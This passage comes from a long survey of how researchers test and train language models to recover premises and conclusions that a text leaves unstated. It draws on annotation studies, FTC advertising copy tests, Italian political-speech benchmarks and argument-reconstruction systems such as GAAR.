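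Adding a mirrored copy of each question to the test removed the main cues. In one original question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, the reason is that people can choose not to use it, and the correct premise is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. In the copy, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, so the correct premise is that all other search engines do redirect to Google. Each option is now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct. BERT's best score on the mirrored test was 53%, and its average was 50%.

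BERT is far weaker than current models, so its score doesn't show what they can do, but the experiment is a useful warning about tests. Researchers who compare two aids could run the same control by asking their judge to choose between the notes without seeing the source text. If the judge picks the same winner as it did with the text, it may be rewarding a confident style or a certain length. Multiple choice also doesn't test the hardest part of the job, because a parent's aid has to come up with the premise about Northfield without seeing it as an option.

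### How far annotators agree

Most of these measures assume that each text has one right reconstruction. Pastor and Oostdijk tested how far people agree by having at least three annotators label each of their 1,482 tweets independently. The labels were "implicit premise", "implicit conclusion" and "none". As a measure of agreement they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is how much the annotators disagreed, and *D*ₑ is how much they would disagree if someone shuffled all their labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

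For the simpler question of whether a tweet contained an enthymeme at all, alpha was 0.516 across the 1,296 tweets labelled by three annotators each, which means the annotators disagreed roughly half as often as chance would predict. Alpha was 0.459 on the other 186 tweets, which all five annotators labelled.

Raw percentages overstate agreement. With all three labels, two annotators gave a tweet the same label 73.4% of the time. But most tweets had no enthymeme, so annotators would agree about 51% of the time by chance, and alpha for the three labels was only 0.453.

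Alpha also ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches of tweets annotated under the same guidelines, and Pastor and Oostdijk attribute most of this variation to who was on each team. While they were developing the guidelines, alpha for the simpler question rose from 0.018 to 0.454 over three rounds. The main changes were requiring annotators to break each argument into premises and a conclusion, and defining more narrowly which subjects counted. Rules that exclude some readings can raise agreement without bringing the remaining readings closer to what the text conveys.

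People agreed least about implied conclusions, which are what the aid is supposed to state. Only 63 tweets ended up with that label, and all five votes matched for seven of them (11.1%), compared with 34.9% of tweets labelled as having implicit premises and 69.0% of those labelled as having no enthymeme. For most tweets, two of the five votes came from validators who had seen the earlier annotations, so fully independent votes would probably have matched even less often.

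These votes also covered only the label, and people can agree on the label while supplying different content. One tweet accused the authorities of using false data to recommend Covid vaccines for children. One annotator supplied the premise that this is an outrage and someone must act. Another supplied the premise that it serves an agenda of control rather than public health, and a third saw no enthymeme.

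A single "gold" answer is a poor target for data like this. If three of five annotators give one reading and two give another, scoring against the majority gives the second reading no more credit than nonsense. A fairer score would credit each reading in proportion to the number of annotators who gave it. That would reward a tool for reporting both readings and indicating that one is less common.

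Even this would measure agreement with a few trained annotators, who read differently from a parent choosing a school. Two other tests come closer to measuring what the author meant and what readers take from the text.

### Texts with a known conclusion

Researchers can know what an author meant if they choose the intended conclusion in advance. They give a writer some facts and a conclusion, and ask for a short text that leads readers to the conclusion without stating it. The tool sees only the text, and a grader compares the tool's note with the hidden conclusion. For AI-written texts, researchers could put the conclusion in an assistant's hidden instructions and then ask the assistant an ordinary question, such as which of two schools to choose.

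The test set would also need texts that imply nothing in particular, because otherwise a tool that reports a hidden message in every text would get a perfect score. Mirrored texts, like those of Niven and Kao, would show whether a tool relies on shortcuts. A counterpart to the school reply might be: "Few parents in your area choose Northfield. Eastgate has had one head teacher in fifteen years. You want a stable start for your daughter." Most of the words are the same, but the reply now favors Eastgate, so a tool that gave both versions the same note would be responding to the vocabulary.

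This test is unreliable when a text doesn't imply what its writer intended. If a writer tries to imply that Northfield is better but no reader would gather that from the text, a tool is right to report nothing, and the test would wrongly count this as an error. So the researchers need to check what readers take from the texts before using them.

### Copy tests and reader panels

Advertising regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, judges an advertisement by what reasonable consumers take from it. When the Commission can't determine this from the advertisement alone, it requires outside evidence, such as a *copy test*, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what it conveyed. Andrews and Maronick (1995) observed that such evidence often carried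 substantial weight in cases about implied claims.

Under the policy, an advertisement can have more than one valid reading. If it conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if only a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers take it that way. A misreading by a handful of people isn't enough, however. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker who sells it in America isn't deceiving anyone.

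The Commission also doesn't assume that readers draw every conclusion a critic fears. It once dismissed a complaint that a company had led people to believe its unmarked goods were handmade by Native Alaskans, because nobody had shown that buyers believed this.

A decision about advertisements for Doan's, a painkiller, closely resembles the school example. The advertisements claimed that Doan's was particularly effective for back pain and that it had an ingredient other over-the-counter painkillers lacked. According to FindLaw, the Commission concluded in 1999 that each claim was literally true, but that together they implied the ingredient made Doan's better than its rivals at relieving back pain.

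In another case, the whole dispute was about what the advertisements implied. In less than four months, Telebrands sold more than 700,000 units and accessories of the Ab Force, a belt that makes the stomach muscles contract electrically. The advertisements never stated what the belt was for, and when a commissioner asked, the company's lawyer answered, "I have no idea, Your Honor." The advertisements showed muscular models wearing the belt and compared it with the "fantastic" belts in other companies' infomercials. The Commission accused Telebrands of implying that the belt caused weight loss, produced well-defined muscles and could replace exercise. Telebrands admitted that all three claims were false but denied implying any of them.

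Commissioner Jon Leibowitz wrote for a unanimous Commission in *In the Matter of Telebrands Corp., TV Savings, LLC, and Ajit Khubani* that the advertisements clearly conveyed all three claims. The opinion focuses on what consumers take away, whether or not the advertiser intended it, but treats proof of intent as strong evidence that the advertisement conveyed the claim. The Commission reached its conclusion from the advertisements themselves, then found that a copy test of the most widely shown television commercial confirmed it.

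The copy test also used a control advertisement, because someone who already thinks such belts build muscle will say so after any commercial for one. Researchers therefore subtract the share of people who report a claim after seeing the control from the share who report it after seeing the real advertisement. In a 2004 brief, the FTC's lawyers called the difference the "net takeaway".

Telebrands objected that the control hadn't fully removed the influence of existing beliefs. According to the FTC's announcement of the decision, the Commission thought any flaw in the test probably helped the company. The advertisements had invited viewers to recall the competitors' claims, so filtering out those memories would remove part of the message.

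A reader panel for a non-verdict aid could work in much the same way. Suppose 100 parents read the school reply and then say in their own words what, if anything, it suggested. Sixty answer "choose Northfield" (conclusion A), 25 answer "something is wrong at Eastgate" (B) and 15 report no conclusion, which makes 85 uptakes. A tool given the same reply lists A and another conclusion, "Northfield gets better results" (C), which no parent drew. Its list covers 60 of the 85 uptakes, and one of its two statements matches a conclusion that readers drew.

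| Tool's list | Uptakes covered | Statements with support |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 85 (71%) | 1 of 1 |
| A and C | 60 of 85 (71%) | 1 of 2 |
| A and B | 85 of 85 (100%) | 2 of 2 |
| A, B and eight that no parent drew | 85 of 85 (100%) | 2 of 10 |

Researchers need both figures, because a tool can cover every uptake by listing everything it can generate. They also need a threshold for support, or a single careless reader could justify almost any statement. The FTC's "significant minority" standard is a reasonable model, and the 25 parents who chose B would probably meet it. A panel of 100 is barely large enough for this, since the margin of error on a result of 60% is about ten percentage points either way.

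Some parents would have favoured Northfield anyway, so a second group could read a control version that gives both schools' popularity and staffing records, with no difference between the schools. If 20 of 100 parents in that group also concluded that Northfield was the better choice, the net takeaway for A would be 40 points.

Panels measure conclusions much better than premises. Readers can't report a premise they accepted without noticing, and those premises most need a note. An indirect question might reveal them. For example, researchers could ask parents who had read the reply to estimate how many head teachers Northfield has had in the past five years. If their estimates were lower than those of parents who had seen only the sentence about the school's popularity, the rest of the reply would have led them to believe something about Northfield's staffing that it never stated.

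## How reliably models recover what is left unsaid

A panel of readers would show whether a model finds the conclusions that parents actually draw from the school reply. Most existing tests instead compare a model's answer with an expert's. Many also make the task considerably easier by giving the model part of the answer, such as the argument's conclusion or the sentence that contains the hint.

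### Explaining implied content in political speeches

In *They want to pretend not to understand*, Paci, Panunzi and Pezzelle (2025) give models a task similar to the aid's. They used 31,822 passages from IMPAQTS, the collection of Italian political speeches that "the Euromonster" and other earlier examples came from. Each passage contains an implicature or a presupposition that experts considered questionable, along with an expert's comment on what it leaves unsaid. In one, a speaker says that Italy doesn't need another government led by Monti, and that the last thing it needs is another one that is "a slave to the banks". According to the comment, this implies that Monti's government is a slave to the banks.

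In a multiple-choice test, models had to pick the right comment from four. The three wrong ones came from other passages, often on the same topic.

| Model or method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 62% |
| Picking the comment that shares the most wording with the passage | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% |
| Estimated ceiling | 91% |

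Word matching works well here because comments tend to repeat their passages, as the comment about Monti does. Only GPT-4o-mini beat it. The model's score fell to 65% when the wrong comments shared a clear topic with the right one, and rose to 73% when there was no clear topic.

Paci and colleagues estimated the 91% ceiling without having anyone take the test. Nine linguists read 126 passages with their comments and reported how much of the preceding speech they needed to understand each comment. Their answers suggested that the available context was enough in 88% of cases, and the researchers added three points for lucky guesses on the rest. People choosing among four comments might well score below 91%.

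In the second experiment, GPT-4o-mini had to write the explanation itself. The prompt stated that the last sentence of the passage had implicit content, so the model didn't have to locate it. Expert linguists graded 150 answers for each of three prompts. They judged 21% fully correct when the prompt only asked for an explanation, 21% when it included four worked examples, and 27% when it explained implicature and presupposition and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Between 33% and 39% of the answers were completely wrong. Roughly another tenth listed several possible readings, one of which was right.

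Even some of the "fully correct" answers would be poor notes. In one passage, the speaker implied that the left-wing government had damaged Italy's image. GPT-4o-mini wrote that the speaker was blaming "politicians", and the human grader accepted this, although a reader would not learn which politicians. However, when Paci and colleagues had the larger GPT-4o grade the answers, it judged about 60% of them completely wrong. Each answer had only one human grader, so agreement between the experts could not be measured.

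The four models Paci and colleagues tested were small even at the time, and they are now old. A current model would probably do better, and developers can also fine-tune models on IMPAQTS, as the next section describes. The study still shows how much the form of a test matters. The same model chose the right comment 70% of the time but wrote a fully correct one at most 27% of the time.

### Detecting implicit content in a marked span

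Later results on the same speeches look far better. *IMPOLS at EVALITA 2026* (Gregori, Paci and Saccone, 2026) describes a two-team contest that used 2,637 excerpts from IMPAQTS, each with one span marked. The baseline was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model prompted without any training on the task.

| Question about the marked span | Best F1 | Baseline F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contain questionable implicit content? | 0.95 | 0.46 |
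| Is the content an implicature or a presupposition? | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Which of three types of implicature is it? | 0.64 | 0.29 |

These questions are much easier than the one GPT-4o-mini had to answer. In one of the speeches, Debora Serracchiani says that a plan by the fishermen's association is sitting in the regional government's drawers, like many other plans. The answers to the first two questions are just "yes" and "implicature", and a system might get both from the scornful wording. To write a note, it would have to work out that Serracchiani is accusing the government of neglecting the fishermen's problems. The marked span also shows the system where to look. The school reply has no marked span, and its hint depends on all three sentences and on the parent's question.

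The way the organisers built the data may also have helped. The team that scored 0.95 trained a language model of about 130 million parameters, tiny by current standards, from scratch and then fine-tuned it on the contest's examples. For the second question, the team prompted the same model instead, and it labelled every span an implicature. Such a model seems unlikely to have detected implicit content by understanding it.

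Annotators marked the positive spans because they contained something questionable, but the description of the data doesn't explain how the organisers chose the spans without implicit content. If those were typically longer, or began and ended at different points in a sentence, a system could learn to tell the two kinds apart without understanding politics. Following Niven and Kao's experiment, the organisers could test for this by training a detector on only the length and position of each span and seeing how close it gets to 0.95.

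The low baseline is also somewhat suspect. Random guessing would score about 0.50 on the first question, so Qwen did no better than chance. Qwen had to judge whether the span contained an implicit meaning that was not "bona fide true", and the prompt didn't explain that technical term. A plainer question might have produced a better score.

Half of the excerpts contained questionable implicit content, probably a much higher share than in ordinary text. If only one in 20 sentences of a newspaper column contained such content, and a detector classified 95% of sentences of each kind correctly, then in 1,000 sentences it would correctly flag about 48 of the 50 with such content. It would also wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950, so half of its flags would be false alarms.

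The best system for telling implicatures from presuppositions misclassified 31 implicatures, and 29 of them were particularized ones, like the hint about Northfield. It made far fewer mistakes on conventional implicatures, which come with words such as "even".

### Supplying premises for a known conclusion

Two papers from 2026 test whether a model can supply the missing steps between a premise and a conclusion. The first, *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, March 2026), combines a language model with a solver check like the one in Ryu and colleagues' work. DeepSeek V3.2 receives a premise and a conclusion and writes one, two or three short statements that link them, and the solver checks whether the conclusion now follows. When comparing logical formulas, the program treats parts of them as equivalent if their embeddings are similar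 enough, so "a tiger is walking" matches "a tiger is moving".

The evaluation used Habernal and colleagues' questions and a set of very short stories. In one story, Jane, who teaches piano, spends the morning with coffee and a book. The unstated link is that none of her students had a lesson that day. The table shows how often the solver found that the conclusion followed.

| Linking premises | Stories | Habernal and colleagues' arguments |
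|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28% |
| The correct premise from the dataset | 52% | 29% |
| One written by DeepSeek | 62% | 48% |
| Two written by DeepSeek | 66% | 50% |
| Three written by DeepSeek | 72% | 56% |

The solver's results are probably a poor measure of whether a premise is right, which would explain why DeepSeek's premises appear much better than the datasets' own. People wrote and checked the premises for Habernal and colleagues' arguments, and adding them made almost no difference. A longer chain gives the program more text to match with the conclusion, which may account for some of the rise.

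More importantly, the prompt gave DeepSeek the conclusion. It also asked for a second chain of statements from the same premise to a neutral or opposite conclusion, so that Feng and Hunter could test whether the solver distinguished the two chains. A capable model can probably connect almost any two sentences. If asked to get from "Eastgate has had three head teachers in five years" to "Choose Eastgate", it could offer "New head teachers bring new ideas." This shows how someone might reach the conclusion, but it isn't evidence that the text relies on that premise. The method also needs a conclusion to start from, whereas Pastor and Oostdijk's definition covers arguments that leave the conclusion out, like the school reply.

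In the August paper, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) gave DeepSeek still more help by also telling it whether the premise supported or attacked the claim. They tested the system on 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts, split equally among supporting, attacking and unrelated pairs. The solver had to recover the relation, which guessing would get right 33% of the time. Its accuracy was about 43% without added premises, 51% with one and 56% with four.

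DeepSeek's statements could reveal the answer it had been given, so 56% is not impressive. DeepSeek wrote no premises for the unrelated pairs, so the experiment can't show whether it would invent a link where none existed.

One example shows why a longer chain can be less faithful. The premise is that landfills smell, and the claim is that they are a bad way to handle rubbish. DeepSeek's single linking premise was that odour is a negative environmental impact. Its longer chain went from odour to poor decomposition, harmful gases, polluted air and damage to human health. The author may have meant only that nobody likes the smell, but a reader who saw the longer chain in a note would think the text relied on a medical claim. Even so, accuracy was highest when the solver received four such steps.

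*Premise Recovery in Software Design* (Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer, November 2026) tested newer models on real documents, the records that software teams keep of their design decisions. An earlier decision counted as a premise of a later one if reversing the earlier one would force the team to review the later one. For example, the developers of a British government publishing system decided to store every edition of a document in the application's own database. This choice depended on their earlier decision to have a local database, which the later record never mentions. The models had to pick a decision's premises from a list of up to 40 earlier decisions.

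Sandulu and colleagues tested seven models with different settings, for a total of 18 configurations. In 17 of them, the model found a smaller share of the implicit premises than of the stated ones.

| System | Stated premises found | Implicit premises found |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 57% | 13% |
| Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning | 93% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | 95% | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 with reasoning | 86% | 90% |

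The table shows the results when models saw part of the text of each earlier decision as well as its title. GLM-5.3 is the one exception to the pattern, and Qwen with reasoning comes close. This suggests that newer models can largely close the gap, although the evidence is limited. There were only 16 implicit premises, so each one accounts for about six percentage points. Two Claude models had labelled them, and when they repeated the work without one of the examples in their instructions, four of the 16 dropped out.

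Reasoning also made Qwen choose more candidates, and the share of its choices that were correct fell from 68% to 62%. When the researchers increased the number of word-matching choices by the same amount, word matching's gain on implicit premises was 69% as large as Qwen's. Most of Qwen's wrong choices were decisions on the same topic as the right one, so they would be hard to notice in a reader's note.

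### Everyday hints

Models have done well for some years on simple conversational hints, like Barb's "I have to work." People average 86.2% on LUDWIG, a benchmark that tests understanding of indirect answers. GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 82.3% after seeing one example and 86.5% after seeing five and reasoning step by step, according to figures quoted in *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026).

Real conversation remains harder, even for recent models. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, July 2026) presents 271 implicatures from invented dialogues, newspaper articles and recorded conversations. A model sees a remark and a possible implied claim, and decides whether the claim is true. The strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people on the newspaper items and on hints like "some", which usually suggests "not all".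 But models struggled to beat chance on hints from recorded conversations. In one, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course," which suggests that the family plays golf there.

A control experiment also casts doubt on some of the successes. In many cases, models accepted the implied claim without seeing the remark or its context, which suggests that they were judging whether the claim was generally plausible. A model might similarly say that the school reply presents Northfield as the more stable school just because popular schools tend to be stable.

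Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested whether models notice when a speaker cancels an implicature. People adjusted easily, but models did worse, especially in realistic conversations. An aid with this weakness could tell a parent that a reply implies Northfield is more stable, even when the reply adds "though Northfield has had four head teachers".

Letting a model reason at length doesn't reliably help. *Entertain, then Cancel* reports one result on the same dataset in which reasoning raised recognition of cancelled implicatures from 46.4% to 94.2% but cut recognition of "some"-type implicatures from 100% to 65.2%. A model that reasons at length about "some" may settle on its literal meaning, which is compatible with "all". The effect also depends on the question format. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the implied reading more often on yes-or-no questions but less often when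 it had to choose between three options. Part of the rise on yes-or-no questions came from a greater tendency to say "yes", which appeared even when the model hadn't seen the remark.

Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave models a short summary of Grice's linguistic theory before 520 multiple-choice questions about irony, metaphor, indirect requests and similar language. Accuracy rose by 3.2 to 9.6 points over the better of two ordinary prompts, and GPT-4o overtook the human score. They also tried invented theories, including one in which meaning depends mainly on the physical distance between speaker and listener, but none did as well as the summary of Grice's theory. However, merely naming the distance theory often worked better than merely naming Grice's, so some of the benefit may come from any prompt that directs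 a model toward interpretation.

*Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) reports an extreme case. Saying that Larry "caused the car to stop" instead of the shorter "stopped the car" suggests that he did it in some unusual way. Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, missed the implication in all 188 test items. It recognized 41 with step-by-step reasoning, and all 188 with a prompt based on the rule that unusual wording signals an unusual situation. The model could apply the rule but needed to be told which one to use. A developer who doesn't know in advance what a text implies can't choose the prompt this way.

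Explaining implicature and presupposition in the prompt helped less with political speeches, where GPT-4o-mini improved only slightly. Understanding politicians' hints often requires knowing who governed when and what they had done, which a summary of Grice doesn't provide. Paci and colleagues suggest giving models such information about the speaker and the period, which an aid could look up.

Larger models tend to understand hints better. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, found that larger models' interpretations of users' messages agreed more closely with people's. One such message is "I don't know how to start this assignment", which is usually a request for advice.

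### Claims that the text doesn't imply

An aid can also attribute a claim to a text that doesn't convey it, possibly because the model falls back on stereotypes. In *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*, Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024) asked two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to state the assumptions behind Italian and English social media messages that were misogynous but not openly abusive in their wording. They checked 150 answers in each language by hand and judged that the models had failed in 68% of the Italian cases and 50% of the English ones. In their view, the models mostly drew on common stereotypes about women instead of reasoning from the message.

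The published examples only partly support this explanation. In several, the model missed the insult. An Italian commenter compared a singer to Moana Pozzi, a famous porn actress, by writing that Pozzi didn't sing but "the job was the same". The model took this to mean that Pozzi was the better singer. In an English example, a man joked that his wife disliked the pet name "sandwich making machine", and the model answered that the text made no generalisation about women. The largest group of errors, 42 in Italian and 34 in English, was a general category of wrong inferences, which Muti and colleagues attribute mainly to stereotypes and misleading associations.

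Muti and colleagues' data could also hide over-attribution. Every message was misogynous, so a model that supplied a stock stereotype would sometimes be right by luck. To measure over-attribution, researchers would need harmless messages as well. Someone who writes "My sister takes the long way round to avoid the motorway" may mean only that her sister dislikes motorways. A model that supplied "Women are bad drivers" would be clearly wrong, but the data contains no cases that could reveal this error.

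*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) provides better evidence by testing models on questions that mean different things in different situations. It gave models a question, a short description of who was asking, and five possible interpretations. In one item, a younger sibling is struggling with heavy groceries and an older one confidently asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but models chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

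Arai and Ren found that models repeatedly interpreted remarks as hostile when people found them kind, and relied too heavily on a single detail. For example, when a parent with a "sheepish expression" asked a child to turn the music down, models interpreted this as an apology for having ignored the child's taste in music, while people took it as a request.

On 400 difficult items, GPT-5 answered 62% correctly and OpenAI's o3, the best model, answered 67%. People averaged 88%. Arai and Ren chose many of these items because models and people had disagreed about them, so the gap is larger than it would be on ordinary questions. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%, although it had also written much of the material.

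Prompts that discouraged hostile or overconfident readings, or that guided a model through a cooperative listener's reasoning, helped small models a good deal. GPT-5 Nano improved from 41% to as much as 73% on the full set, while larger models barely changed. A blanket instruction to be charitable would be risky in a reader's aid, because the aid would miss the nasty insinuations that some texts do contain.

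Models also find meaning where people see none. *Mind the Motions* (2025) tested models on everyday body language and found that they gave psychological meaning to gestures that had none far more often than they dismissed meaningful ones. The wording of a task may have a similar effect on how models read gestures and newspaper columns, though the two are very different. A prompt such as "Explain the implicit content of the following text" implies that the text has some. Paci and colleagues used that wording, and their worked examples all contained implicit content.

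Training on texts with and without implicit content may help with this. In the IMPOLS contest, both teams' systems misjudged the same 12 excerpts. In 11 of these, they missed implicit content that was present, although this may be another effect of how the organisers chose the excerpts.

An invented hostile reading would be especially damaging in an aid that withholds verdicts. Suppose the note on the school reply said, "This reply implies that a parent who chose Eastgate would be careless." The note contains no verdict on the reply, but it would make the assistant look manipulative for something the assistant never conveyed.

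### Which tasks an aid could rely on

The evidence supports some parts of the aid's work much better than others.

| Task | In the school example | How far to rely on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a simple hint when the options are given | Deciding whether Eastgate's staffing record counts for or against it | Fairly reliable in strong recent models, less so for hints from real conversation |
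| Detecting that a marked sentence carries a hint | Flagging the sentence about Eastgate | Reliable after training on similar texts, but unproven on others |
| Linking the text to a known conclusion | Getting from Eastgate's record to "choose Northfield" | Easy to do, but the link may not be the text's own |
| Stating the implied conclusion or premise without help | Writing "This reply points you towards Northfield" | Unreliable in the small models of 2025, and probably better now |
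| Recognising that a text implies nothing, or has withdrawn a hint | Staying silent about a balanced comparison of the two schools | Unreliable, with little direct evidence on persuasive texts |

A developer could avoid some of the tasks models are weaker at by having the aid ask the reader for the conclusion. The aid would begin with "What did you take from this reply?" If the parent answered "that we should choose Northfield", the aid would only have to supply possible links and point out the missing staffing record, so it would be less likely to invent a conclusion. But a parent who hadn't noticed the hint would answer "nothing in particular", leaving the aid with no conclusion to work from. Such readers are an important part of the case for building the aid.

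## How models are trained for the task

When GPT-4o-mini explained the hints in Italian political speeches using only a prompt, at most 27% of its answers were fully correct. Developers can also train a model for the task by fine-tuning it on explanations written by experts or reconstructions produced by software, or by using reinforcement learning to reward good notes.

### Learning from expert explanations

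Paci, Gregori and Panunzi (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to unveil tendentious implicit contents of Italian political communication*, fine-tuned two small open models on 25,000 passages from the same speeches, paired with the experts' explanations. Markers surrounded the words that carried the implicit content. In one passage, a speaker mentions "people who do not vote, who are desperate and disillusioned". The experts explained the implicit content as the claim that people who don't vote are desperate and disillusioned.

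Three annotators then graded 50 new explanations from each model. The table shows how many were fully correct, alongside GPT-4o-mini's results from the 2025 study by Paci and colleagues.

| Model | Implicatures | Presuppositions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 19 of 75 (25%) | 13 of 75 (17%) | 32 of 150 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 4 of 24 (17%) | 19 of 26 (73%) | 23 of 50 (46%) |
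| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 7 of 24 (29%) | 20 of 26 (77%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |

Almost all the improvement is in presuppositions. On implicatures, Qwen got one more right than GPT-4o-mini's success rate would predict, and Llama did worse. Paci and colleagues suggest that trigger words limit what a sentence can presuppose, so a model can learn to infer the claim from the trigger. Training like this should help with "Eastgate has stopped losing its head teachers" but would probably do little for the hint about Northfield, which depends on the parent's question.

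The comparison is rough because GPT-4o-mini's answers had only one grader and its prompt didn't mark the exact words. The study also has no results for Llama and Qwen before fine-tuning. Still, a rise from 17% to more than 70% is probably too large to come from these differences alone.

Some of the remaining errors would be serious in a reader's note. In one speech, Matteo Salvini proudly claimed to have kept an election promise, something he said Italians had forgotten was possible. The expert explained that this implied earlier governments kept no promises. Qwen wrote that the Five Star Movement had kept its promise, and Llama credited the Democratic Party.

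Another error is more debatable. A speaker asked why, after two years of left-wing government, ministers had not called on people to report extortion. The expert wrote that ministers had made no such call, while Llama wrote that the government was not interested in reporting extortion. Paci and colleagues count this as a mistake, but some listeners probably drew that conclusion. Fine-tuning on expert explanations teaches a model to find what experts find, which may differ from what readers conclude.

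The training data also lacked passages with nothing to explain. A developer would need to add ordinary passages paired with empty notes, or the model would not be trained to leave a note empty.

### Arguments written backwards

Expert explanations are expensive, so some researchers generate training data by machine. For *DeepA2*, Betz and Richardson (2021) used a program that chose a valid pattern of inference and filled it with a topic such as badminton or cooking. The program then wrote a text that presented the argument badly, by leaving out premises or conclusions, adding irrelevant sentences and obscuring the logic. Because the program started with the complete argument, every text came with a correct answer.

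Betz and Richardson trained T5, an early language model, on 21 small tasks, such as finding the reasons in a text or translating a premise into logic. They could link these tasks in different sequences, for example by giving the model the text again along with its first reconstruction of the argument. On topics absent from the training data, about 72% of the reconstructions were valid. When they tried 16 sequences on each text, at least one almost always produced a valid reconstruction.

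This was a test of validity more than of faithfulness, because the training taught the model to turn any text, even a plainly fallacious one, into a valid argument. Validity alone doesn't determine which premise to add. In one of Betz and Richardson's examples, a text claims that destroying human embryos is unethical because killing innocent human beings is wrong. One reconstruction adds the premise that a human embryo is an innocent human being. Another adds that if killing innocent human beings is wrong, then killing a human embryo is wrong. Betz and Richardson call the two equally legitimate, but the second premise is the trivial conditional. The first would be much more useful in a note, because it states the claim people disagree about.

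Developers have since reused this kind of data with larger models. *Argunauts Training Phase I* (2025) describes training Llama 3.1 8B on a million examples, a quarter of them based on DeepA2. Half of the examples were general instructions, included to preserve the model's other abilities. Stahl, Ziegenbein and colleagues had a similar aim in *ArgInstruct*, where they wrote instructions for 105 tasks involving arguments.

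### Reconstruction with feedback

Real arguments don't come with a complete version to work back from. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, built the AAR engine to reconstruct them automatically. They wanted to find mistaken criticisms in peer reviews of AI papers, which often rest on a false premise that the reviewer never states. The engine works in a loop:

1. A language model copies out the criticism's conclusion and reasons word for word.
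2. With the reviewed paper available, the model writes out the premises and conclusion and translates them into logic.
3. A solver checks whether the premises entail the conclusion, and the model checks that the conclusion isn't also one of the premises.
4. The model translates the logic back into English, which makes the structure of the argument clearer.
5. A model judge compares the result with the original criticism.

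If the reconstruction fails at step 3 or step 5, the engine sends an explanation back to step 2 and tries again, up to ten times. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 running the engine, feedback raised the share of valid reconstructions from 89.5% to 100%. Human ratings of faithfulness rose from 2.91 to 4.47 out of 5.

In one case, a reviewer wrote that the authors could have tried a cheaper method and that the results would be interesting. Without feedback, the model generated the conclusion that the authors *should* have tried it. This reconstruction was valid, so a solver could not have detected the exaggeration. With feedback, the model generated only the conclusion that the method would have been interesting to evaluate.

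AAR did much worse on arguments outside peer review. In their 2026 paper, Ryu and colleagues therefore built GAAR, which adds a check for fallacies at the start, removes unused premises, and has the judge assess accuracy, completeness and parsimony separately. They illustrate it with a short argument from a debate about abortion. The author says that we allow contraception, that abortion likewise prevents the development of a potential human being, and that the morning-after pill makes the comparison even closer. The author concludes that we should allow abortion too. GAAR processes this in six stages:

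1. **Fallacy detection.** The model labels the argument a false equivalence.
2. **Reconstruction.** It writes six premises. One says that if two practices both prevent the development of a potential human being, and we allow one, we should allow the other.
3. **Translation to logic.** It turns each premise and the conclusion into a formula.
4. **Solver check and pruning.** The solver finds the argument valid and removes the premise about the morning-after pill, because the proof doesn't need it.
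5. **Translation back to English.** The model rewrites the remaining formulas as sentences.
6. **Faithfulness feedback.** The judge rejects the general premise because it would also cover abstinence, which the author didn't intend.

In the second round, the model limits the premise to contraception and abortion, and the judge accepts it.

Three of these stages would cause problems for an aid that is meant to avoid verdicts. GAAR gives the label "false equivalence", which is a verdict on a contested argument, to the model that writes the reconstruction, so hiding the label from readers would not remove its influence. Pruning removes the comparison to the morning-after pill, which may be what persuades some readers. The narrower premise is less informative than the general one because it adds little beyond the claim that this particular step is acceptable.

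GAAR can also achieve validity easily. When an argument's premises support its conclusion without entailing it, the instructions allow the model to add the trivial conditional that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. GAAR doesn't run the solver check on arguments with formal fallacies.

### How faithful GAAR is

Ryu and colleagues compared GAAR, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with models that received only a prompt. A model judge picked the more faithful reconstruction in each pair. In the last column, 50% would mean a method was as faithful as GAAR.

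| Method | Valid | Preferred to GAAR for faithfulness, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted, with reasoning | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted, highest reasoning setting | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| GAAR | 100% | – |

GPT-5.2 came so close to GAAR that the judge's mistakes could account for the gap. The judge was wrong on about one in nine of the pairs a human expert checked, and none of the checked pairs included a reconstruction by GPT-5.2. The repeat evaluations with other judges don't show whether the gap is real either, because they used a combined score in which a valid reconstruction automatically beat an invalid one, and GPT-5.2's were often invalid. A developer who cares mainly about faithfulness might therefore do nearly as well by prompting a strong model.

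Inside GAAR's loop, the judge was told to apply the principle of charity and prefer the strongest sensible reading, but the instructions for the final comparison were to give no credit for improving the argument. GAAR may therefore have repaired some arguments that it should have left alone, and any training data made with it would include those repairs.

### Training on GAAR's output

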